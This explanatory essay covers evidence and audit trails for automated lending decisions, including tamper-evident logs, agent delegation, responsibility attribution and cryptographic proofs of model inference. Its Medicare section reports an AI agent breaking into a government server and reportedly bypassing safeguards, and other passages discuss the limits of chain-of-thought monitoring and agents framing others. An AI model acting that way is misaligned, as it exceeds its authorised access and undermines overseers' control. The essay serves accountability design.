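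Roth opposes a general rule excluding machine statements, partly because the hearsay rule centres on oaths and cross-examination, which do not suit machines. Jeffrey Bellin disagrees. In the abstract published in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), he proposes extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, so that judges can use the existing framework to decide which ones to admit. He worries mainly about witnesses who simply repeat a chatbot's conclusions about the defendant. Roth's approach is more useful for an inquiry inside the lender, because Pryce has the scanner and can test it herself.

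### Why self-reports are still worth having

Checking all 4,000 monthly refusals properly, at 12 minutes each, would take 800 hours. Reading the software's log takes a tiny fraction of that, and most of the log is probably correct. Roth herself thinks the move from human to machine evidence has made fact-finding more accurate on the whole. Barez and colleagues want people to keep using chains of thought for communication and monitoring, as long as nobody treats them as a sufficient explanation. They also cite a warning that experiments with hints can overstate the problem. Any careful reader can spot some faults, such as a calculation that gives one side of a triangle as 16 in one step and 13 in the next.

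However, a good overall record is weaker evidence in a disputed case. The scanner misreads one payslip in a thousand, but suppose 40 refused applicants complain in a month that their recorded income is wrong, and ten of them are right. The scanner's error rate among those complaints is one in four.

Chains of thought are most useful as leads. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), Anthropic's researchers concluded that monitoring them can flag bad behaviour but cannot rule it out. Suppose, for illustration, that having children improperly counted against people in 100 of the month's 4,000 refusals, and that the agent's reasoning mentions children in 40 of those and in no others. A text search finds those 40 within minutes, but 60 of the remaining 3,960 refusals are still bad. The absence of any mention of children is therefore little reassurance, since it only lowers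 the chance that a refusal is bad from 2.5 to 1.5 per cent.

### Grading the lender's statements

A system's report of trouble is enough to open an inquiry, because checking a false alarm takes only time. A routine measurement needs corroboration once someone disputes it or a decision about blame depends on it. A reassurance is not evidence on its own if the system could easily have produced it when it was false.

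| Statement | Grade | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Log entry: "review skipped" | May open an inquiry | The officer's own account, since she may have read the file on paper |
| The agent's reasoning mentions the applicant's children | May open an inquiry | The result when someone runs the application again without that information |
| The agent reports that it deleted a file | May open an inquiry | The place where the file should be |
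| Recorded income: 1,400 | Needs corroboration | The paper payslip or the employer |
| Time of the decision and version of the model | Needs corroboration | A copy that the lending software cannot alter |
| Reason code: "insufficient income" | Needs corroboration | The result when someone enters the correct income |
| "Officer review complete" | No weight alone | A separate list of file openings, and the officer's account |
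| The agent reports that the payslip matches the form | No weight alone | A person's comparison of the paper payslip with what the applicant entered |
| The agent's reasoning does not mention gender or children | No weight alone | Refusal rates for otherwise similar applicants |
| A LIME or SHAP chart in which gender has no importance | No weight alone | The model's decisions about real men and women |
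| The agent reports that nobody can undo a change | No weight alone | An attempt to undo it, on a copy if possible |

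## Recording decisions outside the system's control

Pryce cannot make some of these checks yet, because the lender has no separate list of file openings and no second copy of its timestamps. The lender has to start collecting both before anyone complains, because without them nobody can work out a month later whether an officer opened a payslip. It can design these records around the rule that the component under review must not write, edit or select the evidence about itself.

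Editing is the easiest of these to prevent. If the lender copied its software's log to a locked archive every night, the software could no longer alter old entries. But it would still have written them, so the archive would preserve "officer review complete" for files that nobody had read. Selection is easier to overlook. Suppose a separate program keeps the record, but the lending software sends it an event only when the lending software detects a problem. The archive would contain nothing about the van buyer, because the software detected no problem with her payslip.

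Whether evidence is independent depends on what someone is investigating. The model's copy of the income figure it received is good evidence about the scanner, because the scanner cannot change that copy, but poor evidence about the model. So having several systems each write part of the record is safer than trusting one system to write it all.

### Where to record

An automated decision has to pass through other systems before it affects anyone, and the lender can record it at those points. The gateway, the program that accepts applications from the website and the branches, receives the payslip before the scanner does. It can store a timestamped copy before passing the file on. If the lender also routes traffic between the scanner and the model through the gateway, it can keep the figure the scanner sent to the model.

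The systems that carry out a decision can each record the instruction they received and what they then did. For a loan refusal, these are the loan ledger, which closes the application, and the service that sends the letter. For a payment, it would be the payment system. The absence of PxDx letters, which helped Cigna against three of its patients, was evidence of this kind, but weaker because Cigna itself kept the records.

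The identity service, which checks passwords and security keys when staff log in, can record who approved a loan refusal. Otherwise the lending software fills in the officer's name, and could put it on files it closed automatically after she had gone home.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a similar record for systems built on language models. Its example is a hypothetical bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank needs to know which version of the chatbot was running, what instructions it had and who had approved its release, but this information is scattered across configuration files and email threads. In the proposed design, small programs attached to existing tools send each event to a shared log. The log also records human approvals, including the decision-maker's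 name, the reasons, the scope and any conditions.

The paper's small working version departs from the rule in two ways. Request logging runs inside the application that serves the model, so a fault in that application could also affect the logging. Users of the approval tool enter the name of the decision's owner themselves, so they could enter the wrong one. A lender could fix both problems by moving the logging to a separate gateway and taking the name from the identity service.

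### One refusal, field by field

If the van buyer's payslip came in again under the new arrangement, the record of her refusal might look like this.

| Field | Entry | Who writes it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Image of the payslip, received 09:14:02 | The gateway, before the scanner gets the file | What information did the lender have? |
| Figure sent to the model | 1,400, at 09:14:05 | The gateway, as the figure leaves the scanner | Where did the error enter? |
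| Model and policy version | Model 7.2; policy 31, minimum income 2,000 | The release service, which installs models and settings | Who chose the rule, and can someone run the case again? |
| Output | Refuse, "insufficient income", at 09:14:06 | The gateway, as the result leaves the model | What did the software propose? |
| Approver | Officer 2, security key used at 15:40:31 | The identity service | Who could have stopped the refusal? |
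| Files opened | Application form at 15:39:50; no request for the payslip image | The document store | Did the approver look at the evidence? |
| Source of authority | Pryce's assignment, and her instruction allowing officers to approve refusals | A register that the head of compliance keeps | On whose behalf did the officer act, and who must answer? |
| Action | Application closed at 15:40:33; letter sent at 17:05:00 | The loan ledger and the letter service | What happened to the applicant? |

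The image clearly shows 2,400, so the error must have entered at the scanner. The officer approved the refusal 41 seconds after opening the form and never requested the payslip. That is good evidence that she didn't check the income, if she could have seen the payslip only in the document store. If a branch had also sent her a paper copy, someone would have to ask her whether she had checked it.

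Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that an audit trail shows the order of events but not what caused them. The version field helps because Pryce can use it to identify which model to rerun with the correct income and see whether the misreading changed the decision.

The source of authority connects a refusal to the person who must answer for it and to the reasons for the policy. Pryce writes down her reasons for the 2,000 minimum once, when she approves policy 31, and every refusal under that policy can refer to them.

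### What a self-driving car records

Car regulators have already dealt with a narrower version of this problem. When a car that can steer itself on a motorway crashes, investigators need to know whether the software or the person in the driver's seat was in charge. UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers automated lane keeping systems and requires each car to have a data storage system for automated driving. Doherty (2021), in *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD*, writes that a UN working group on such devices was to find a function that can establish what caused a crash and the status of both the driving system and the driver.

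The device records when the driving system goes on or off, including when the driver takes over by steering, braking or accelerating. It also records requests for the driver to take over, the start of the manoeuvre that stops the car if the driver doesn't respond, emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions and severe failures. Each entry gives the type of event, the reason where there is one, and the date and time, accurate to one second. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version.

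Suppose the entries show a request to take over at 14:31:05, the driver taking the wheel at 14:31:12 and a collision at 14:31:13. The full sequence shows that the software was driving until one second before the collision, and that the driver was slow to respond to its request. Someone who knew only that the driver was in control at impact would blame the driver.

The regulation does not set the memory's size, but the manufacturer must document it. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest ones. The data must survive a severe crash, and the manufacturer must protect it against manipulation. But the device only partly satisfies the rule about independent evidence, because many of its entries come from the driving system's own signals. It does not record what the car's cameras detected or whether the driver was watching the road. A separate event data recorder, required under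 another regulation, records the crash itself.

Regulators are extending the idea to other automated vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA*, the UN group has moved its guidance on data storage into a broader regulation on automated driving systems. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) advised the British government on what the next generation of devices should record to help monitor safety as well as investigate crashes.

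The lender could usefully copy the practice of recording a request for a person to take over separately from the takeover itself. In its system, the request occurs when the software puts a refusal in an officer's queue, and the takeover occurs when the officer opens the evidence. The line "officer review complete" does not distinguish between these two events.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it performs in use. Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep any logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The system's purpose may call for a longer period. Banks and other financial institutions subject to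 EU governance rules keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires. Like the duties on human oversight, these duties will apply to credit scoring from December 2027.

The Act lets a high-risk system write its own log. Articles 19 and 26(6) refer to logs that the system generates automatically, and Article 12 does not require anything outside the system to write or check them. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. There is no such list for credit scoring, so a lender could probably comply with a log that recorded an income of 1,400, a refusal and a completed review, though it would be useless to the van buyer.

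The phrase about control can also leave the lender with no logs to preserve, if the supplier runs the scanner on its own computers and keeps the logs there. The lender's contract should therefore require the supplier to send it a copy of the logs every day. Six months is also a short time to keep logs, since the dispute about responsibility in the TSB case took almost five years.

### The Medicare portal breach

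In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the government heard about it in September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI was using the agent internally and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. At 4 or 5 am on 19 June, Australian time, it got into Services Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service.

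OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff saw the email the following afternoon. By 15 September they had confirmed that the website was vulnerable, but the news didn't reach the prime minister's office until nine days after the email.

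According to the email, the agent had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It had read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records, personal information or credentials, or had deleted anything. The government said the agent accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

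Confirming that the website was vulnerable showed that the agent could have got in, but not what it did inside. To know that, Services Australia would need its own record of every instruction the server carried out and every file it sent. The agent could create files on that server, so it might have been able to change a record kept there. A receiving system that an intruder can control should therefore send its record somewhere else as events happen. Such a record would also make it easier to assess OpenAI's reassurance that there was "no evidence" of access to patients' records, since a lack of evidence means little unless the record would have captured any such access.

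The record should also show what people did before the breach. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that the model bypassed safeguards during training, whereas Information Age describes an agent that lacked the usual safeguards of public models. Both may be true, but different people would be answerable in each case. If somebody decided to run the agent with fewer safeguards, that person should explain why. If the agent got around a safeguard, the people who designed and tested that safeguard should explain how it failed. The record should also identify who set the task and who gave the agent internet access.

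OpenAI gave the public someone to question in its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who apologised to a parliamentary committee in October, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. The company had already conceded in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation and that it should have responded better.

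The date when OpenAI first knew of the breach also matters. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) found the timing and method of the disclosure inadequate. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting within a fixed period. If that period starts when a company discovers an incident, a company that records the discovery date itself could choose a convenient one. The date of the breach could also cause confusion, since it was still 18 June in San Francisco, so each entry needs a time zone as well as a time.

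The breach also shows that keeping records is not enough. OpenAI had kept enough information about its agents' runs to find the incident in a later review, but it took nearly eight weeks to do so.

### Chains of agents

If Pryce gives the work to AI agents, her authority may pass through several programs before anything happens. A case agent might ask a document agent to read the payslip and a debt agent to check the applicant's borrowing, then instruct the ledger to close the application. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) warn in *Who Governs the Machine?* that agents pass instructions and credentials along chains in which organisations rarely assign accountability or verify identities cryptographically. If all three agents log in to the ledger as "lending service", the ledger cannot record which of them gave the instruction.

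Each agent needs its own identifier, preferably a new one for each task, so that an investigator can tell Monday's run of a document-processing agent from Tuesday's. A standard called SPIFFE already gives programs an identity that they can prove cryptographically. That identity shows which program acted, but not on whose behalf.

Authenticated delegation links each action to the person who authorized it. When Pryce logs in, the identity service issues a credential containing her name, the case agent's identifier, the actions she permits and an expiry time. The case agent can then obtain a narrower credential for the document agent, such as one that allows it to read a single payslip within the next ten minutes. This new credential refers back to Pryce's. Before the ledger closes an application, it checks the whole chain of credentials and stores it with the action. If the document agent tried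 to close the application itself, the ledger would reject the request because nobody had authorized the agent to do that.

A valid chain proves that Pryce permitted a type of action, but not that she wanted the result. Kurtz and Krawiecka point out that individually authorised steps can add up to something nobody approved. Suppose Pryce allows the case agent to request missing documents and to close incomplete applications. The agent could ask a self-employed applicant for a payslip, wait a week and close the file when none arrives. The applicant would lose her loan without any officer reviewing a refusal. To prevent this, the ledger could treat any closure without a loan as a refusal and require an officer's approval.

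Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. Under this voluntary framework, organisations should limit risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls and help users act responsibly. It recommends giving each agent a unique identity linked to a supervising agent, a human user or a department, recording delegations clearly, and preventing people from giving an agent more authority than they have themselves. It also recommends human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action.

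This is sensible advice, but connecting an agent only to a supervising agent or a department could bring back the problem of many hands. The lender should also require every chain to begin with a named person. The ledger should reject any agent credential that leads back only to "Lending Operations".

### Audita's attempt to calculate responsibility

Even a complete chain does not show how much each agent contributed to a harmful result. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) propose a method for working this out in groups of AI agents, robots and people. Each participant signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it acted on. It also states the effect it intends, such as "application closed", so an investigator can compare this with what happened.

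When something goes wrong, Audita first discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome. It then looks for the smallest set of messages or omissions, *X*, whose change would have prevented the outcome, if necessary while holding some other facts, *W*, as they were. The members of the set each receive a degree of responsibility:

ρ = 1 / (|*X*| + |*W*|)

Here |*X*| and |*W*| are the numbers of items in the two sets. A participant in several such sets gets its highest score.

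Suppose the document agent reads an income of 2,400 as 1,400, and the debt agent attaches somebody else's debts to the same application. Either error would have been enough for a refusal, so correcting only one would not change the outcome. The smallest set of errors whose correction would reverse the refusal contains both, and no other facts need to be held fixed, so each agent has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If the income had been the only error, the document agent would score 1. An officer who had a duty to stop the refusal and failed to do so would also score 1, which is possible because the scores need not add up to 1.

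Audita then checks whether each participant broke a duty that someone had registered for it in advance. The officer might have broken a duty to open the payslip. An agent that accurately passed on the incorrect figure would have helped cause the refusal without doing anything wrong. Before reporting a cause, Audita reruns the events with that cause changed to confirm that the outcome becomes less likely.

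Du and Chen tested Audita on language models that worked together on school mathematics problems. A planner divided up the work, three solvers produced answers, an aggregator combined them and a verifier checked the result. In 138 of the 145 failures, a solver and the aggregator shared responsibility, much as the scanner and the officer do at the lender. They compared Audita with using a language model to identify a culprit from the log, and measured error by adding up the differences between the reported and the correct degrees of responsibility. The language model's error was 0.589, compared with 0.159 for the version of Audita suitable for everyday use.

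A further test used more than 1,000 simulated incidents with structures based on 42 public records of robot accidents. Audita made no errors, while the best language-model judges averaged 0.303. In 300 other incidents that were nobody's fault, Audita named nobody, but the language models named someone every time, even though they had been told they could answer "none".

These scores are biased in Audita's favour, because the researchers calculated the correct answers using the same definition of responsibility that Audita uses. A judge that can name only one agent was bound to do badly when the correct answer was two equally responsible agents. A simplified version of Audita picked the right agent in 40.8 per cent of 184 existing logs from another benchmark, which could not be rerun. The language models picked the right agent in 41.3 to 51.1 per cent.

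A pair of simulated accidents strongly supports recording actions at the receiving end. The log contained the same two commands in both accidents. In one, both commands took effect, and in the other, a lock stopped the second from taking effect. Any method that relied only on the logged commands had to give the same verdict for both accidents and so be wrong about one. The lender would have the same problem if it recorded two instructions to close an application but not which of them the ledger had carried out.

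The tests of manipulation were also encouraging. When the researchers forged messages in an unsigned copy of the record, they framed an innocent participant in all 450 attempts, but the forgeries had no effect on the signed version. Participants with valid signatures could still arrange for an innocent one to actually contribute to the harm, and did so in all 600 attempts. The victim had broken no duty, however, so Audita never found it culpable.

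Du and Chen's guarantees assume that someone can run the system again exactly, that all communication passes through the record, and that nobody steals a signing key. When they moved 31 per cent of the coordination outside the record, some of the responsibility became invisible, although Audita did not shift it to anyone else. The results also depend heavily on the registered duties. Changing the standard while holding the facts constant reversed the finding on culpability in 69.8 per cent of cases. Du and Chen offer the results as evidence to inform human and legal judgement, not to replace it.

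All the incidents so far are simulated, so the lender should not let Audita decide whom to discipline. But it could adopt the signed messages that cite their sources. It could also write down each participant's duties before anything goes wrong, which would require Pryce to decide now whether an officer must open every payslip.

### Cost, privacy and staff surveillance

Storage is cheap for the lender. If each of the 20,000 monthly applications includes a one-megabyte image, the images take up 20 gigabytes a month, and an ordinary disk can hold several years of them. Building the gateway, connecting it to the ledger and paying someone to maintain it will cost far more. Large networks of agents can produce millions of records, and Ojewale and colleagues accept that people will need software to search and summarise them. If the lender has to economise, it could keep full records of refusals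 and of a random sample of approvals. The gateway should draw the sample, because a lending system that chose which cases to record would again be selecting its own evidence.

Privacy is a more serious objection. A payslip can reveal an applicant's employer, her pension contributions and perhaps her trade union, and a second copy increases the risk of theft. Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording as little personal content as possible and logging every access to the record. The lender could store each image once, under strict access controls, and put only a reference to it in the rest of the record. It could delete the image when the time for complaints has passed and keep the less sensitive fields longer. But deleting images immediately after the decision would be a mistake, because the van buyer's image is the only thing in the record that shows she earned 2,400.

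The officers may object most of all, because a list of file openings also shows when they work slowly or go to lunch. Ojewale and colleagues warn against using audit trails to justify surveillance of workers. The lender can reduce this risk by recording only the use of official powers, such as opening evidence or approving a refusal, and leaving out keystrokes and screenshots. The head of compliance could hold the list and release entries only for a complaint or an audit. The officers should be able to see their own entries. If Pryce later accuses an officer of carelessness for spending forty-one seconds on a file, the record may help the officer by showing how many other files were waiting.

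The list should also cover managers' decisions. If the lender records every file an officer opens but not Pryce's decision to assign two people 200 refusals a day, any inquiry will find plenty of evidence against the officers and none against her.

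## Making the record tamper-evident and complete

Once the gateway, the identity service and the loan ledger write the record, the lending software can no longer alter it, but a person still could. If the van buyer complains, for example, a manager worried about the 41 seconds an officer spent on her file could ask a database administrator to change the time. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) points out that logs are ordinary files that people can easily rewrite to show events that never happened. Intruders often do this to hide how they got in. Organisations usually respond by restricting access or sending logs to a separate computer, which helps, but whoever administers that computer could still alter them.

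The administrator can still change an entry in a tamper-evident log, but anyone who kept a short number computed from the log before the change can detect it.

### Hashes and hash chains

A cryptographic hash function turns a file into a short number that serves as its fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a fingerprint. Ojewale and colleagues' working audit trail uses SHA-256, a standard hash function that produces a 32-byte fingerprint whatever the file's size.

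In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the one before:

h(i) = H(h(i − 1), entry i)

In a toy version that anyone can check on a calculator, each fingerprint is the remainder after adding the entry to the previous fingerprint, squaring the sum and dividing by 997. The entries are the seconds an officer spent on three files, and the chain starts from 1. The first entry is 95, so the sum is 96, its square is 9,216 and the first fingerprint is 243. Later, the administrator changes the second entry from 41 to 241.

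| Entry | Original seconds | Original fingerprint | Seconds after the change | Recalculated fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 243 | 95 | 243 |
| 2 | 41 | 896 | 241 | 958 |
| 3 | 120 | 361 | 120 | 579 |

If the administrator changes only the time, an auditor who recalculates the second fingerprint gets 958 but finds 896 in the log. If she also replaces 896 with 958, the third fingerprint no longer matches. The toy function would be useless in practice, because changing 41 to 1,038 leaves every fingerprint the same. SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible fingerprints, so finding such a substitute is practically impossible.

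However, the administrator can recalculate every fingerprint from the altered entry onwards, which produces a consistent chain and takes a computer less than a second for 20,000 entries. She could also delete the last entry, and the first two would still match. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or shortened the log, but this is true only if the auditor knows the correct last fingerprint from another source. If the lender had emailed 361 to the ombudsman on the evening of the refusals, an altered chain ending in 579 would fail the check. Ojewale and colleagues suggest depositing fingerprints with an outside service as a stronger option. For the lender it is essential, because the people with a motive to alter the log work in the same building as the administrator.

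### Proving when a record existed

Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta introduced this way of protecting records in *How to time-stamp a digital document* (1991). They wanted to certify when someone had created or last changed a file, although files are easy to alter without leaving a trace. They designed procedures that would prevent anyone from back-dating a document, even with the time-stamping service's help. The service would not need to see the document or keep any records.

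A year later, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) set out the two principles behind the method. To prove that a document existed before a certain time, its owner must use it to cause an event that others can observe, such as printing its fingerprint in a newspaper. Proving that it was created after a certain time requires including something nobody could have predicted before then, as kidnappers do when they photograph a hostage with that day's paper. The lender mainly needs the first kind of proof, because the temptation to rewrite an entry usually comes after a complaint.

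### Merkle trees

Publishing the last fingerprint of the day protects the whole chain, but it is an awkward way to check one refusal. The ombudsman would have to recalculate the chain from the van buyer's entry to the end, and would need every later applicant's entry to do so. A Merkle tree, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, avoids this by combining fingerprints in pairs. For four decisions A, B, C and D, it works like this:

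AB = H(H(A), H(B))

CD = H(H(C), H(D))

root = H(AB, CD)

The lender publishes only the root. If the van buyer's refusal is C, the lender gives her the entry itself, the fingerprint of D and the combined fingerprint AB. She calculates the fingerprint of her own entry, combines it with D's, combines the result with AB and compares the answer with the published root. The two fingerprints she received are an inclusion proof, and she can learn nothing useful about the other applicants from them.

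Each extra level doubles the number of decisions the tree can hold. Fourteen levels hold 16,384 and fifteen hold 32,768, so a proof for one of the lender's 20,000 monthly decisions needs 15 hashes, or 480 bytes. The lender could print that as a square barcode on a letter. If it built a new tree of about 1,000 decisions every evening, the proof would need only 10 hashes and could go out the next morning. Months later, the van buyer could show whether the entry the lender gave the ombudsman was the original.

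Loan records are easy to guess, so someone who had the fingerprint of a neighbour's entry could work out the neighbour's income by trying plausible figures until the fingerprints matched. The gateway should therefore add a long random number to each entry before calculating its fingerprint, and disclose that number only to people entitled to see the entry. For payslip images, the entry should contain only the image's fingerprint, so that deleting an image later does not break the tree.

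### Certificate Transparency and its witnesses

The web already uses Merkle trees this way on a very large scale. A browser trusts a website's identity because a company called a certificate authority has signed its certificate. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Someone used one of them to spy on people in Iran, and Google had no list of issued certificates where it could have spotted the false one earlier. Engineers at Google then designed Certificate Transparency, in which authorities submit the certificates they issue to public logs built as Merkle trees. Chrome and Safari reject certificates that lack signed evidence of submission. Site owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. A log operator can also prove, with another short list of hashes, that today's tree contains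 all of yesterday's, unchanged.

But a dishonest operator could keep two trees, showing the victim's browser one that includes the false certificate and Google one that does not. Both trees would be consistent and every inclusion proof valid, so nobody would notice unless the victim and Google compared roots. The lender could do the same by giving the van buyer a root calculated with 41 seconds and the ombudsman a root calculated with 241.

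Outside witnesses can stop the lender from getting two conflicting roots accepted. A witness receives each new root, checks that the new tree extends the last one it saw, and signs the root. Suppose the lender's witnesses are the ombudsman, an audit firm and a consumer charity, and people accept a root only if at least two of them have signed it. The lender would then need at least one witness to sign both conflicting roots, because any two pairs of the three share a member. Collusion is a concern even in well-designed schemes. In *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures*, Mike Just demonstrated a collusion attack on Haber and Stornetta's original scheme and used it to stress how hard it is to build a secure protocol even from secure parts.

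### Committing to a rule without publishing it

A lender may have good reasons to keep its rules secret. Applicants who knew the model's criteria could tailor their applications to them, and the lending formula may be a trade secret. Kroll and colleagues also argue that publishing a program would not be enough, because readers could not tell whether the lender had used it for a particular decision. They propose instead that organisations commit to a rule in advance.

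A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. The lender calculates a commitment from policy 31 and a secret opening key, and publishes the commitment where its date is beyond dispute. Nobody can work out the policy from the commitment. But if the lender later reveals the policy and the key, anyone can check that they match the commitment, and no other policy will match it. Suppose the lender answers the van buyer's complaint by claiming that its minimum income was always 2,500, so it would have refused her even at 2,400. The ombudsman can require the lender to reveal the policy and the key, which will show that the minimum was 2,000.

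The lender could publish one commitment to a minimum of 2,000 and another to 2,500, then open whichever suited it. A public register that accepts only one commitment for each period would prevent that. The lender could also commit to nonsense or destroy the key. Kroll and colleagues admit that observers would then know the lender had misbehaved but not what it was hiding. They suggest the authority could punish the lender and assume the worst about the missing policy.

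Kroll and colleagues would add a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why, so that checking doesn't have to wait for a dispute. For each decision, the lender would publish commitments to the policy, the applicant's data and the outcome, then prove that applying the policy to the data gives that outcome, without revealing any of them. A proof can also show that the policy has a particular property, such as that an applicant's score would have been the same if their gender had been different. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies similar tools to secret surveillance orders. In that design, judges, police and companies publish commitments to their actions, prove that they behaved consistently and jointly calculate overall statistics.

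Pauline Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replied that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes, because bias often comes from society, not the code. She is right about discrimination. A model that ignores gender but rewards unbroken employment will still disadvantage many mothers, even if the lender could prove that it applied the model perfectly. Kroll and colleagues' method is more convincing for the narrower purpose of showing that everyone faced the same rule.

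If the lender keeps full records of only a random sample of approvals, someone could rerun the draw until an embarrassing file was left out. To prevent this, the lender could announce a formula in advance and apply it to Saturday's national lottery numbers to choose which of the week's approvals to keep full records of.

### Proofs about language models

A zero-knowledge proof about a short lending formula takes fairly little computation, but a language model does billions of calculations for each token (a word or part of one). *DiFR* (November 2025) reported that one general-purpose method takes about 2,646 seconds, or 44 minutes, per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, and called such proofs impractical for production. A more specialised system from 2024, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters.

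The resources needed have since fallen sharply. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic announced FlashProve in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). The system is meant to let users check that a reply came from the model the provider named, not from a cheaper substitute. The same month, Tomer Solberg's *Sable* (2026) described another system and compared all three.

| | zkLLM | FlashProve | Sable |
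|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion, of which each token uses about 16 billion | Qwen2.5, 32 billion |
| Text covered | 2,048 tokens | 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Time on one graphics processor | 803 seconds | 223 seconds | 92.5 seconds |
| Picoseconds per parameter used and token | 30.2 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Keeps the model secret | Yes | Yes | No |

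Part of the improvement comes from faster processors. Proving still takes far more computing resources than running the model. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives FlashProve's overhead as 70 to 95 times, and Solberg puts Sable's at 41 to 50 times. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token of the reply, while Sable's proofs cover the whole reply. A Sable proof costs 6.4 cents, takes up 134.8 mebibytes, and can be checked on a single processor core in about 19 seconds.

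If the lender used an agent that read 4,096 tokens for each refusal, proving all 4,000 refusals would cost about $256 a month. One graphics processor would need 103 hours, and the proofs would take up about 565 gigabytes. The lender could afford this, but Solberg warns that about 20,000 of these proofs would reveal a secret model's parameters. If the lender proved every decision, it would reach that number in a month. Sable therefore suits models that anyone can download.

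Both new systems prove statements about a version of the model that calculates only in whole numbers. Providers normally use approximate decimal arithmetic, which can give slightly different results on different machines. In one test, Sable's version chose the same next token as the ordinary model at 86.3 per cent of positions, so the lender would have to make its real decisions with the whole-number version for the proofs to cover them. In August, a company called Attestable announced a competing product with the same restriction, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* (2026).

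*FlashProve-Next* (Liang Song, 2026) proposes spot-checking as an alternative, which leaves the ordinary model unchanged and proves only randomly chosen pieces of its work. Ten random checks will miss every wrong piece only once in 1,024 attempts if half the pieces are wrong, but about 90 per cent of the time if 1 per cent are wrong. With Song's default settings, a provider could skip just under half the calculations and still pass.

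*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that also relies on random samples. Committing to a record of the model's entire calculation took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof on a 7-billion-parameter model. In exchange for this speed, the method replaces cryptographic assumptions with an assumption about how well a checker can tell different models' calculations apart.

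The lender doesn't need these proofs for its own scoring model. If it has kept version 7.2, an auditor can quickly run the van buyer's application through it again. Proofs become worthwhile when a supplier refuses to let anyone else run its model.

### Hardware attestation

Some processors can calculate a fingerprint of the software they run and sign it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. This is called attestation. If the scanner's supplier used such processors, the lender could check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the version it had tested. A match would show that the supplier had not switched to a cheaper scanner. The software still runs at close to its normal speed, which is why, according to noze, companies already use attestation in production.

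The lender would have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Song lists the manufacturer's keys, the chip's built-in software and its resistance to indirect attacks among the things that could fail. noze adds that Nvidia's H100 processor does not protect against sophisticated physical attacks. This is a weakness here because the supplier whose honesty is in question keeps the machine in its own building. Still, few suppliers would take a processor apart to hide the use of an older scanner, so attestation is probably the best value for the lender.

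### True copies of false entries

All of these methods could have worked correctly and the refusal would still have been wrong, because none of them would have corrected the van buyer's income. The hash chain would preserve the figure of 1,400, a zero-knowledge proof would confirm that policy 31 refuses people who earn 1,400, and attestation would confirm that the supplier had run the approved scanner.

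Tamper evidence does protect the document that exposes the error. Because the gateway recorded the fingerprint of her payslip image before the scanner received it, nobody can later replace the image with a blurred one and claim the mistake was understandable. When the lender corrects her income, it should add a new entry that refers to the old one. Editing the old entry would break the chain and erase the evidence that the lender once believed the wrong figure.

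Events that never reach the log are harder to detect, because a chain that never included a decision is as consistent as a complete one. The remedy is to compare the log with a count that someone else keeps. If the loan ledger shows 20,000 decisions for the month and the log shows 19,940, then 60 decisions need explaining.

The lender should match the two lists by application number, not just compare totals, since 100 missing decisions and 40 duplicates would also leave a difference of 60. If the 60 missing decisions are consecutive, that suggests the gateway was down for 27 minutes, because the lender makes about 133 decisions an hour. If they are scattered but all from one branch, that suggests staff there have found a way around the gateway. The lender refuses one application in five, so about 12 of the 60 should be refusals, and an innocent fault is unlikely if 50 are.

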